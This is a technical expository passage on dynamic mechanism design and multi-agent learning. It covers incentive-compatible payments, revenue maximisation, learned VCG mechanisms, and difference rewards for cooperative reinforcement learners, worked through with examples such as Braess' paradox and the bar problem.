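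The planner can wait until agent 2 has tried the machine, and then pay agent 1 according to what agent 2 reports. Agent 1 then wants delivery only if the machine works. Agent 2's own payment must not depend on this second report, so agent 2 is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Sequential problems offer many such opportunities because later information can expose an earlier lie. Liu (2018) uses payments that depend on later reports to build efficient mechanisms for interdependent values that change over time.

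### Honest reports and obedient actions

So far, the planner has carried out the decisions itself. If the agents carry them out, the mechanism also has to get them to obey. A driver may report her position honestly, accept a job and then do it carelessly where the dispatcher cannot see. Economists call this *hidden action*, as opposed to hidden information.

Suppose that two drivers share a van. Driver 1 can leave it in good order, which costs her 1 and raises the chance that driver 2 completes a fare of 10 from 0.5 to 0.8. This would increase the expected system value by 2. If the dispatcher fixes all payments before driver 1 hands over the van, she has no reason to make the effort. If the dispatcher instead pays her whatever driver 2 earns, the effort raises her expected pay by 3 and costs her 1. Payments that depend on other agents' actual results can therefore reward good actions as well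 as honest reports.

The dynamic pivot payment is less reliable when agents can hide their actions, because it charges for the effects of the action the planner ordered. An agent that secretly does more damage does not pay for it now, and may pay less later because the others have less left to lose. Csóka lists the balanced team and Guaranteed Utility mechanisms, but not the dynamic pivot mechanism, as covering hidden actions.

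Honesty and obedience have to be tested together, because an agent can combine a lie with a disobedient action. For example, a driver might falsely report that her van is in bad condition and then drive slowly to support the claim, even though driving slowly would gain her nothing after an honest report.

### When the designer wants revenue

A designer that wants to maximise its own income instead of the system value has to consider the *information rent*, the gain that an agent keeps because only it knows its type. For example, suppose a seller with no costs faces a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Selling every time is efficient, but a price low enough to ensure this would earn nothing. The seller's best price is 1/2, which yields a sale half of the time and an average revenue of 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then keeps a rent of 0.3, because the seller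 cannot tell this buyer apart from one with a value of 0.5.

Myerson showed in 1981 that such a seller should replace the buyer's value $x$ with a *virtual value*, $x-\frac{1-F(x)}{f(x)}$, where $F$ is the distribution of values and $f$ its density. The subtracted term reflects the extra rent that selling to this buyer leaves to buyers with higher values, who could imitate him. In the example, the virtual value is $2x-1$, and the seller should sell whenever it is positive.

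Alessandro Pavan, Segal and Juuso Toikka (2014) developed the general theory for values that change over time. Yoon derives the case of two periods, in which the buyer learns his value $x_1$ in period 1 and $x_2$ in period 2. The virtual value in period 2 is

$$\psi_2(x_1,x_2)=x_2-\frac{1-F_1(x_1)}{f_1(x_1)}\,I(x_1,x_2),\qquad I=-\frac{\partial F_2(x_2\mid x_1)/\partial x_1}{f_2(x_2\mid x_1)}$$

where $F_1$ is the distribution of the first value and $F_2$ that of the second value given the first. Pavan, Segal and Toikka call $I$ the *impulse response*. It measures how much a small increase in the first value raises the second. The seller chooses sales to maximise the total virtual value, and this rule can be made truthful if the virtual values increase with the buyer's values.

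For example, let $x_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $x_2=\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is new information that is independent of $x_1$. The impulse response is then $\alpha$, and the seller should sell in period 2 if $x_2$ is at least $\alpha(1-x_1)$. If $\alpha=1$, the value never changes, and a buyer with $x_1=0.4$ gets nothing in either period. If $\alpha=1/2$, the same buyer gets the good in period 2 whenever $x_2$ is at least 0.3. If $\alpha=0$, the seller should always sell in period 2. The buyer earns rent only on what he knew at the start, and he knew nothing about $x_2$ when he signed the contract, so the seller can charge him its average value in advance and then give him the good for free. If values keep changing in this way, the impulse response falls to $\alpha^{t-1}$ by period $t$, and sales become almost efficient.

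Collusion reduces revenue as well as efficiency. Larionov studies how a seller who repeatedly faces the same colluding bidders can respond by changing the minimum price over time.

Maximising revenue also requires much more commitment than maximising the system value. Suppose $\alpha=1/2$, the buyer reported $x_1=0.4$, and his value in period 2 is 0.25. The contract forbids a sale, although both sides would gain from one at a price such as 0.1. If buyers expect the seller to sell anyway, those with higher first values will understate them and wait for the discount. An efficient planner has no reason to abandon the original policy, because a policy that maximises the system value at the start is still the best one in later periods. Bergemann and Välimäki draw this contrast, and cite a result by Marco Battaglini that the revenue-maximising seller's commitment problem is less severe when buyers'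 values change than when they stay constant.

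## Keeping incentives when the decision policy is approximate or still being learned

The mechanisms described so far rely on the planner following an optimal policy. In most real problems, there are too many states to compute such a policy, and an approximate one can give agents a reason to lie.

In the earlier example, a seller with one item does best to wait until period 2, in case agent 2 arrives with a value of 10. Suppose the seller uses a shortcut and sells at once to anyone who reports more than 5, the average value of keeping the item for agent 2. This shortcut leaves out the fact that agent 1, who values the item at 6, will still be there in period 2. Under delayed VCG, agent 1 expects a payoff of only 1 if it reports honestly, the same as when the rules forbade the seller to wait. If it reports 4, the seller waits and agent 1 expects a payoff of 3.

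The lie raises the system value from 6 to 8, so agent 1 gains exactly the value lost through the seller's shortcut. But agent 1 can correct the mistake only because it knows the shortcut and expects agent 2 to be honest. If many agents distort their reports to correct the planner and one another, nobody can say how good the result will be.

### Planning by sampling

In the example, agent 1 could not have gained more than the 2 that the shortcut lost. David Parkes, Dimah Yanovsky and Satinder Singh build on this fact in *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design*. Their planner uses *sparse sampling*, a method by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng that estimates the best action in the current state without computing a policy for every other state. The planner simulates each possible action several times and records the reward and the next state. It repeats this from each next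 state, down to a fixed depth, and then calculates values backwards from there. An action's value is the average, over its samples, of the reward plus the value of the next state. A state's value is the value of its best action.

With three actions, six samples of each and four periods of lookahead, the simulation has $18^4$, or about 105,000, final branches. The computation grows exponentially with the number of periods but doesn't depend on the number of states. The method suits online VCG because computing an agent's payment requires the system's value only in the state where that agent arrives, with and without the agent.

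Suppose the sampled policy's expected value is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every state, and let $C$ be the value the others could expect without agent $i$. Under delayed VCG, if the others are honest, an honest agent $i$ who arrives in state $h$ expects at least $V^*(h)-\varepsilon-C$. A lie can only change the planner's decisions, and no decisions are worth more than $V^*(h)$, so a liar expects at most $V^*(h)-C$. Lying therefore gains an agent at most $\varepsilon$, which makes honest reporting an $\varepsilon$-Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

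Online VCG also uses estimated values in the payments. Parkes, Yanovsky and Singh calculate that this changes an agent's expected payment by at most $3\varepsilon$, and conclude that an agent can gain at most $4\varepsilon$ by lying. But the error could lower the payoff from an honest report and raise the payoff from a false one, so their argument supports only a bound of $7\varepsilon$. Both bounds shrink in proportion to the planner's error.

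They tested the method on the café's WiFi problem, with 50 periods, five channels and up to five arrivals per period. The mechanism produced more value than the best fixed price, especially when demand was moderate, and it usually collected more revenue as well. To compare it with the exact optimum, they had to use a smaller problem, with two channels and at most two arrivals per period. On that problem, sampling achieved up to 96% of the optimal value in less than 1% of the computing time.

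These experiments measured value, revenue and computing time, but not what an agent could gain by lying. The theoretical limit on that gain is also weak, because $\varepsilon$ is a share of the whole system's value. If 100 agents each receive a value of 1, a 4% shortfall is 4, so the theorem does not rule out a lie that gains several times what any one agent receives. The real gain should be much smaller, because a single agent can probably correct only a few of the planner's mistakes. An agent would also have to know the planner's algorithm and find the mistakes, which may take more effort than the gain is worth.

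### Two meanings of "online"

In online mechanism design, agents arrive over time but the planner knows the probabilities. In machine learning, "online" usually describes a learner who must decide while the rewards or transition probabilities are still unknown or keep changing. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) studies a setting with fixed transition probabilities and a reward function that may change after every step, possibly in the worst way for the learner.

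No learner can match somebody who knew all the rewards in advance. The usual yardstick is the best *stationary* policy, a single rule for choosing actions that stays the same throughout. A learner's *regret* after $T$ steps is the amount by which it falls short of the best such policy in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

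The first expectation is taken under policy $\pi$ and the second under the learner's actual choices. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step tends to zero. Regret of $\sqrt{T}$ comes to 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.001 per step, while regret of $T^{2/3}$ comes to 10,000, or 0.01 per step.

The regret bounds in *Online Markov Decision Processes* depend on the process's horizon time and the logarithm of the number of actions, but not on the number of states. An earlier version, *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004), also showed that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transition probabilities change too. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gives a method with a regret bound for that case. The method is efficient when the learner is compared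 with only a modest number of policies. For fixed transitions, *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) extends regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ beyond *ergodic* processes, in which every policy keeps returning to all the states.

These results protect a learner even when an adversary chooses the rewards, but they don't give agents a reason to report truthfully. If the rewards are agents' reports, low regret means only that the planner did nearly as well as the best fixed policy, as measured by those reports. A mechanism that learns must also set payments that make truthful reporting worthwhile.

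### Why the payments need their own data

The VCG payment compares what the other agents get with what they could have had without agent $i$. To learn the second amount, the planner has to evaluate a policy it never carries out, since agent $i$ is present.

Suppose a regulator leases a licence in every period to one of two firms with unknown earnings. The first turns out to earn 1 per period. After a few trials, the regulator is confident that the second earns less than 0.9. An ordinary learning algorithm would stop trying the second firm, because that is enough to choose the first. But the first firm's payment should equal the second firm's earnings, and the regulator still can't tell whether those are 0.2 or 0.8. It can find out only by leasing the licence to the second firm more often, even though that firm earns less.

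As a rough calculation, suppose the planner explores for $K$ of $T$ rounds and loses about 1 in each, or about $K$ in total. Estimates from $K$ observations typically have an error of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the later payments are wrong by about $T/\sqrt{K}$ in total. The sum $K+T/\sqrt{K}$ is smallest when $K$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and its minimum is also of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, exploring for 10,000 rounds loses about 10,000 and leaves payment errors of about another 10,000. Exploring for only 1,000 rounds would leave payment errors of more than 31,000. Payment errors move money from one party to another without reducing the system value.

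Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* that this rate is the best possible for a market that restarts every episode. Their seller explores for about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ episodes, ignoring rewards and seeking out the situations it knows least about, so that it can use the data to evaluate any policy, including policies for a market without one of the agents. It then uses the data to choose a policy and set payments. The regret in system value, each agent's regret and the seller's regret all grow at most as $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can keep all of them below that order.

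A seller may instead have only past records and no chance to experiment. In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) learn the mechanism from $K$ recorded episodes. Their error shrinks as $K^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes. The error also depends on what the records cover. If the old policy nearly always served agent $i$, the records contain little information about how well the other agents could have done without $i$, and the error bounds are looser.

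The choice of payment determines who bears the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the seller can tell from the records that the others could have had between 8 and 10 without agent $i$, and that they get between 5 and 6 with it. The seller can charge the agent as little as $8-6=2$, which favours the agent, or as much as $10-5=5$, which favours the seller. Lyu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a government allocating public goods should choose the low payment, while a firm that wants profit would prefer the high one.

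In both models, the seller observes the state of the market, and each agent's private information is a reward function that never changes. If the transition probabilities are known, each agent could report its whole reward function at the start, and the one-off VCG argument would make honesty a dominant strategy. Neither model covers agents whose own states are private and keep changing, such as the taxi drivers.

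### Learning in a market that never restarts

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) drops the assumption that the market restarts. The seller runs one auction after another in a market whose state depends on earlier allocations, and everyone cares about their long-run average payoff. The seller knows which states and allocations are possible but not the transition probabilities or anybody's rewards, including its own. Bidders don't know their rewards in advance either. Each learns its reward after an allocation and then reports it, truthfully or not.

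If $J(\pi;R)$ is the long-run average reward under policy $\pi$, $R_{-i}$ is the total reward of everyone except bidder $i$, and $\pi^*_{-i}$ is the best policy for them, the payment per round that the seller wants to learn is

$$p_i^*=J(\pi^*_{-i};R_{-i})-J(\pi^*;R_{-i})$$

The seller works in episodes, although the market itself carries on from one to the next. Each episode has four steps.

1. **Waiting.** The seller switches to a new policy and charges nothing while the market settles into its new long-run pattern. In episode $k$ this takes about $\log k/(\alpha S)$ rounds, where $S$ is the number of states and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. The wait has to be short, because bidders can profit from lies that win them items in free rounds.
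2. **Charging.** The seller keeps the same policy and charges each bidder a fixed amount per round. This step grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$ and lasts long enough that the seller will almost certainly try every allocation in every state.
3. **Estimating.** From all the rounds so far, the seller calculates a range of plausible transition probabilities, and an upper and a lower estimate of each reward. The ranges narrow as the observations accumulate.
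4. **Planning.** The seller solves one optimisation problem to find the next policy and one more for each bidder, to find out how well the others could do without that bidder.

The optimisation problems are linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. Each unknown $q(s,a)$ is the share of time the market spends in state $s$ with allocation $a$, so the average reward is the weighted sum $\langle q,R\rangle=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)R(s,a)$. The seller considers only policies that spend at least a share $\delta$ of the time in every state-allocation pair. It must therefore keep exploring, which provides the data for the hypothetical markets in which one bidder is absent.

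The new payment is

$$\hat p_i=\max_q\,\langle q,\hat R_{-i}\rangle-\langle\hat q,\check R_{-i}\rangle$$

where $\hat R$ and $\check R$ are the upper and lower estimates and $\hat q$ belongs to the policy that the seller will carry out. With high probability, this slightly overcharges every bidder. Swapping the two estimates, and choosing the policy in the first term accordingly, slightly undercharges them instead.

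Forced exploration does not by itself give bidders a reason to lie. The seller chooses the best policy from a limited set and uses the same set to calculate what the others could have had without that bidder. A bidder's payoff is the highest system value within that set, minus a term it cannot affect, so the usual Groves argument for truthful bidding applies. It did not apply to the shortcut at the start of this section because the seller failed to choose the best policy available to it.

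Leon and Etesami bound the seller's regret, the bidders' combined regret, and the regret in system value, which is the sum of the other two because payments only move money between the seller and the bidders. All three grow at most as $\varepsilon T+T^{2/3}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the average loss per round from forced exploration. They say that a seller who knows $T$ in advance can make $\varepsilon$ small enough to reach $T^{2/3}$, the best rate for markets that restart. That seems too optimistic, because the second term of their bound also contains a factor $\delta^{-1/3}$, and reducing $\varepsilon$ generally means reducing $\delta$. If the two are proportional, the best rate the bound can give is about $T^{3/4}$.

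An honest bidder's average payoff is at least zero in the long run, whatever the others do, but it can be negative for many rounds first. With ten states, three possible allocations, $\alpha=0.05$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\zeta=0.05$ (the parameter that sets how often the guarantees may fail), the formulas give a first episode of about 51,000 rounds. Throughout that episode the seller has no data and charges every bidder 1 per round, the most that any allocation could be worth to them, so a bidder who was free to leave would do so.

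### Searching for better truthful mechanisms

The planner can also use learning to choose the mechanism itself. Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, search by computer for truthful mechanisms that pursue goals other than system value, such as revenue. They consider *affine maximisers*, which give each agent a positive weight $w_i$ and add a bonus $b(s,a)$, called a boost, to each action in each state. The planner then follows the policy that maximises

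$$W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(s_t,a_t)+b(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big]$$

Agent $i$ pays the loss that its presence causes to the rest of this sum, divided by $w_i$. If $W_{-i}(\pi)$ is the same sum without agent $i$'s reward, and $\pi^*$ is the chosen policy, the payment is

$$p_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_\pi W_{-i}(\pi)-W_{-i}(\pi^*)\Big]$$

Subtracting this from the agent's expected reward gives a payoff of $\frac{1}{w_i}\big[W(\pi^*)-\max_\pi W_{-i}(\pi)\big]$, with $W$ calculated from the agent's true rewards. This has the Groves form, so truthful reporting is best for any weights and boosts, provided the designer fixes them before seeing the reports. Setting every weight to 1 and every boost to 0 gives ordinary VCG.

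A boost for keeping an item works like a minimum price. For the earlier buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a boost of 0.5 for not selling produces the revenue-maximising price of 1/2, whereas VCG would charge nothing. Weights can handicap a strong bidder. If a bidder with weight 2 reports 3 and a rival with weight 1 reports 5, the first bidder wins because $2 \times 3 = 6$ exceeds 5, and pays $5/2=2.5$.

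Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, when at least three outcomes are possible and agents may value them in any way, affine maximisers are the only decision rules that payments can make truthful. Restricting the search to this class therefore excludes no truthful rules in that setting, but it does exclude some in narrower settings, such as selling a single item.

Curry and colleagues treat the search as two nested problems. The outer problem chooses weights and boosts, and the inner one finds the optimal policy for each draw of the agents' rewards. A small change in a boost usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged but occasionally makes it change abruptly, so the results for a single draw give no useful gradient. Revenue averaged over all draws does change smoothly almost everywhere. Curry and colleagues estimate its gradient either by making small random changes to the parameters and comparing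 the results, or by adding a small term to the inner problem that makes its solution vary smoothly.

The table gives some of their results, for agents whose values or costs come from the same uniform distribution. In the sales, each bidder wants one item. In the scheduling problem, tasks arrive one at a time and the planner wants to minimise the time from the last assignment until every worker has finished.

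| Setting | Measure | VCG | Best affine maximiser found | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, 3 items | Revenue | 0 | 0.72 | – |
| 4 bidders, 3 items | Revenue | 0.60 | 0.91 | +52% |
| 5 bidders, 2 items | Revenue | 1.00 | 1.01 | +1% |
| 2 workers, 5 tasks | Finishing time | 1.01 | 0.88 | −13% |
| 3 workers, 4 tasks | Finishing time | 0.61 | 0.60 | −2% |

VCG earns nothing when there are enough items for everybody, and boosts help most when competition is weak. With three bidders and three items, the theoretical optimum is to offer each bidder a price of 1/2, which earns 0.75 in total. The search came within 4% of that revenue. In scheduling, VCG minimises the total work and may overload the fastest worker, whereas boosts can depend on who is already busy.

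Curry and colleagues use the approximation only to search for a mechanism. When they evaluate one, they solve the inner problem exactly, so a poor choice of boosts lowers revenue but never gives agents a reason to lie. Solving it exactly limits the method to small problems. For larger ones, they suggest deep reinforcement learning, but the inner policy would then be approximate, and the guarantee would again depend on how good that policy is.

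### Learning minimum prices from bidders' behaviour

Shen, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions*, do not require truthful bidding. They study the Chinese search engine Baidu's auctions for advertising slots. Advertisers with higher bids get better slots and pay an amount based on the next bid down, or the minimum price set for them if that is higher. Bidding one's true value is generally not the best strategy in these auctions. The researchers predict from data how advertisers will respond to a change in their minimum prices, rather than assuming an equilibrium.

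In the MDP, the state describes each advertiser's recent distribution of bids, an action sets the minimum prices, and the reward is Baidu's revenue. A neural network trained on eight months of data predicts the next day's bids from the previous four days' bids, clicks and payments. The planner searches five steps ahead, and at each step considers lowering a minimum price by 5%, keeping it or raising it by 5%. The study covers 400 keywords for which at most three advertisers supply at least 80% of the revenue, because minimum prices matter little when many advertisers compete.

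In simulations, this planner earned more than fixed minimum prices, including those Baidu was using, and more than a simpler method that adjusts one price at a time. But the simulated advertisers behave as the neural network predicts. Real advertisers who realised that their bids today determine their minimum prices tomorrow might bid differently, and the old data would not show how.

### Can agents manipulate the learning?

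When a seller is learning what price a buyer will accept, the buyer can push the price down by refusing offers they would otherwise take. Suppose a seller offers the same buyer an item in each of 100 rounds, and the buyer values each item at 10. The seller asks for 8 in the first ten rounds. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at 8, and otherwise it falls to 5. Buying every time gives the buyer $100\times2=200$. Refusing for ten rounds forgoes a gain of 20 but then gives $90\times5=450$. Curry and colleagues cite Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2014) on buyers who manipulate a seller's learning in this way.

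Under a learned VCG mechanism, a bidder has less influence, because its payment depends on the other bidders' reports. It can still affect which allocations the seller chooses, and therefore what data the seller collects. For example, the version of Leon and Etesami's payment that favours the seller includes an allowance for uncertainty about the others' values. If a bidder understates its value early, the others win more items, so the seller learns their values sooner and the allowance shrinks. Leon and Etesami also warn that in a market that never restarts, a dishonest bidder could steer the market into a bad state, and the seller might need many rounds to recover.

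Forced exploration limits the damage because the seller keeps returning to every state and allocation, whatever the bidders report. Leon and Etesami prove that the total a bidder can gain by lying over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average gain per round tends to zero. The proof assumes that the other bidders' strategies are stationary, meaning that their reports depend only on the current state and allocation. This is true of honest bidders, but not of bidders who react to one another or use their own learning algorithms.

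The bound is also of little use for bidders who care more about the near future or plan to leave, since a gain that is negligible over a million rounds may be large over the first thousand. With learned prices, impatience can instead help the seller. If the buyer in the example values each round at 80% of the one before, buying every time is worth about 10, and refusing for ten rounds is worth less than 3.

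## Rewards that align cooperative learners with a common goal

The bidders and taxi drivers in the earlier sections have their own goals, and the designer can only adjust prices. An engineer who trains a fleet of delivery robots sets the robots' goals. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) point out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that such a designer does not need mechanisms that elicit honesty, because the agents have no prior interests to protect. The designer can also measure the system value after each run.

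The difficulty is in how the robots learn. Each robot runs its own reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries actions, records the rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned the most reward. If the designer chooses the rewards badly, a robot may become very good at something that harms the fleet, or its reward may be too noisy for it to learn which of its actions helped.

### Local rewards at cross-purposes

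Rewarding each learner for its own results can lower the system value, even when that value is the sum of those results, because one learner's improvement may reduce the others' results by more than its own gain.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) illustrates the problem with six drivers who travel between two towns. There are two routes, each with a narrow stretch and a wide one. When $x$ drivers use a stretch, it costs each of them $10x$ if it is narrow and $50+x$ if it is wide. With three drivers on each route, everyone's cost is $30+53=83$. Then a shortcut opens that connects the two narrow stretches at a cost of $10+x$, so that a driver can avoid both wide ones. The traffic settles with two drivers on each old route and two on the shortcut. Four drivers now use each narrow stretch, and everyone's cost rises to 92, an example of Braess'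 paradox, in which adding a road makes every journey worse.

No driver has a reason to give up the shortcut. If one shortcut driver returns to an old route, his own cost rises from 92 to 93, although the total for all six drivers falls from 552 to 524. If the other shortcut driver then takes the other old route, the total falls to 498 and each driver's cost returns to 83. Learners rewarded only for lowering their own travel cost will not make these moves.

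### A team reward is aligned but noisy

The designer can instead give every learner the system value as its reward. With this *team reward*, the driver who leaves the shortcut gains 28, the full amount he saves the group, and no learner can benefit from harming the others.

A team reward works poorly in large systems because it also depends on everyone else's actions. Suppose 100 cabs each earn a daily profit that fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 10. One cab compares two waiting places, one of which earns it 5 more per day. Judging by its own profit, it needs about 32 days at each place before the difference is twice its standard error. The total profit of all the cabs has a standard deviation of 100, so with a team reward the cab needs about 3,200 days at each place. The time required grows in proportion to the number of cabs, and the other 99 cabs are changing their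 behavior in the meantime.

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compares team rewards to stock options. Options give employees a stake in the company's success, but they usually work better in small companies, where employees can see how their own work affects the share price.

### Alignment and learnability

Let $a_i$ be learner $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of all the others, and $G(a_i,a_{-i})$ the system value. A reward $r_i$ is *aligned* if, for any two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$ and whatever the others do,

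$$\operatorname{sgn}\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]=\operatorname{sgn}\big[G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_i',a_{-i})\big]$$

Wolpert and Tumer call a system with such rewards *factored*. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they prove that a reward is aligned exactly when it has the form $r_i=\Phi_i\big(a_{-i},G(a)\big)$, where $\Phi_i$ increases with $G$. The learner's own action can therefore affect its reward only through the system value $G$, while the others' actions can affect it in any way.

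If all rewards are aligned and no learner can do better by changing its own action, no change by a single learner can raise the system value, though simultaneous changes by two learners still might. Suppose two robots can move a crate only by pushing together. Moving the crate is worth 10, and a robot that pushes alone wastes energy worth 1. If both are idle, neither gains by starting to push, so they can remain idle under any aligned reward.

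*Learnability* compares how much a reward responds to the learner's own action with how much it responds to everyone else's:

$$\Lambda_i(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|r_i(a_i',a_{-i})-r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big|}{\mathbb{E}\,\big|r_i(a_i,a_{-i}')-r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big|}$$

The expectations are over alternative actions $a'$. The numerator is the signal, which is the effect of the learner's own action on its reward, and the denominator is the noise from other agents' actions. For the 100 cabs, a team reward has a learnability of roughly 0.1, because random changes by 99 cabs move the total about ten times as much as a change by one. Multiplying a reward by a constant scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so it does not improve learnability.

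A reward that depends only on the learner's own action has no noise, but it often cannot be aligned. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and choose sides $a_1$ and $a_2$, each 1 or −1, and the system value is $a_1a_2$. Robot 1's best side depends on robot 2's choice, but a reward based only on robot 1's side always favours the same side, or neither, so it is wrong half of the time. Designers therefore look for the most learnable reward among the aligned ones.

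### Subtracting what the others would have achieved anyway

A large class of aligned rewards comes from subtracting a term $h$ that does not depend on the learner's own action, so that $r_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-h(a_{-i})$. The proof takes two lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-r_i(a_i',a_{-i})&=\big[G(a_i,a_{-i})-h(a_{-i})\big]-\big[G(a_i',a_{-i})-h(a_{-i})\big]\\
&=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_i',a_{-i})
\end{aligned}
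$$

The designer is free to choose an $h$ that cancels as much of the noise as possible. The *difference reward* uses the system value with the learner's action replaced by a fixed *default action* $c_i$:

$$D_i(a)=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i})$$

Wolpert and Tumer call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. The name fits best when the default is to be absent. The 100 cabs' profits do not affect one another, so the other 99 profits cancel out of each cab's reward, and 32 days are again enough.

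With absence as the default, a driver in the road example bears the whole cost that his trip adds to everyone's journeys. In the congested network, that cost is 153 for a driver on the shortcut and 125 if he moves to an old route, so he moves. Once three drivers are using each old route, the cost is 105 for each driver, and switching to the shortcut would raise it to 131, so nobody goes back.

Garrido-Merchán proves that replacing a team reward with difference rewards changes neither the equilibria in which nobody randomises nor the steps by which a single learner can improve. Difference rewards can speed up learning, but staying idle therefore remains an equilibrium for the two robots. A designer who already knows something about good behaviour can build that knowledge in through reward shaping. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine reward shaping with difference rewards in *Potential-Based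 Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

### Which default action?

Any fixed default keeps the reward aligned, but some leave more noise than others. Suppose a robot chooses between task A, worth 1, and task B, worth 0. Depending on what the other robots do, both tasks may be worth an extra 10. If the default is idleness, the reward is 1 or 11 for A and 0 or 10 for B. If the extra 10 comes up half the time, the robot needs about 200 trials of each task to see the difference clearly. If the designer instead subtracts the average value of the two tasks given what the others are doing, the reward is always 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so one trial of each is enough.

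In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer show that, under mild approximations, this kind of average is the best term to subtract, and they call the resulting reward the *aristocrat utility*. In practice, the average depends on how often the learner chooses each action, and those frequencies change once the learner responds to the new reward, so the reward goes out of date. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this problem by using a fixed default close to the average action. The default can be something no agent could do, such as making one-seventh of a visit to a bar on each night of the week.

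### When early actions have later effects

The two-line proof requires that the subtracted term not depend on the learner's action. This condition is easy to violate in a sequential problem. Suppose robot 1 can spend the morning either delivering a parcel worth 2 or opening a gate. If the gate is open, robot 2 makes a delivery worth 10 in the afternoon. The designer calculates robot 1's difference reward from the record of the day, using idleness as the default action.

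| Robot 1's morning | System value | Reward if only its own morning is replaced | Reward if robot 2's afternoon is replaced too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel | 2 | $2-0=2$ | $2-0=2$ |
| Opens the gate | 10 | $10-10=0$ | $10-0=10$ |

If the designer replaces only the morning's work, robot 2's delivery remains in the record and the subtraction cancels it. The delivery happened only because robot 1 opened the gate, but robot 1 gets no credit for it, so robot 1 learns to deliver parcels.

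The *effect set* of an action consists of everything, for all agents and at all later times, that would change if the learner changed that action. Wolpert and Tumer replace the whole effect set with fixed values. The subtracted term then doesn't depend on the action, so the proof works again. The designer needs only the actual record, the effect set and the formula for the system value, and doesn't have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The altered record may even describe something physically impossible.

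The drawback is that everything in the effect set stays in the reward, so robot 1's reward now rises and falls with robot 2's performance in the afternoon. An effect set that is too large still gives an aligned reward but adds noise, and one that includes everybody gives the team reward minus a constant. An effect set that is too small reduces noise but risks misalignment. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave out minor effects on purpose, when they expect the gain in learnability to outweigh the loss of alignment.

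They tested the idea on simulated data networks, in which each router decides where to send packets next. They described their estimate of the effect set as crude. It covered all the traffic bound for the same destination in the same short period, along with some lasting effects on the router's load, but ignored how one router's choices might change what other routers learned. Routers that always used the lowest-cost available path had costs per packet up to 32% higher than the learners did, despite having more information about the loads. The learners also almost always avoided Braess' paradox.

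### Sixty agents and a crowded bar

The main test of default actions, in Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, is a 60-agent version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. In the simplest version, each agent chooses one of seven nights every week to visit a bar. A night with $x$ guests adds $x\,e^{-x/3}$ to the system value, so a night contributes most with three guests and less as more come.

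The bar has far too many agents, so spreading them evenly over the week gives a system value of about 3.5. The best arrangement gives 6.6, by putting three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, where they get very little enjoyment. If the reward were an agent's own enjoyment, any of the 42 would gain by moving to a quieter night. A difference reward keeps them where they are, because adding a fourth agent to one of the quieter nights lowers that night's value by about 0.05.

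Each agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each of its seven possible actions, giving more weight to recent weeks, and tends to choose the actions with the highest estimates. A "temperature" parameter controls how random its choices are. In five further versions, each action covers between two and six nights, and the ideal number of guests rises with the number of nights. Wolpert and Tumer averaged the results over 20 runs, using a temperature that suited each reward. The second column of the table refers to the one-night version.

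| Reward | What an agent must know to compute it | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Attendance on all seven nights | Poor in every version, and worse when agents attend more nights |
| Difference reward, default: absent | Attendance on its own night | Good, with a slight drop when agents attend more nights |
| Difference reward, default: every night | Attendance on the other six nights | Poor when agents attend few nights, but as good as the average default at six |
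| Difference reward, default: average action | Attendance on all seven nights | Good in every version |

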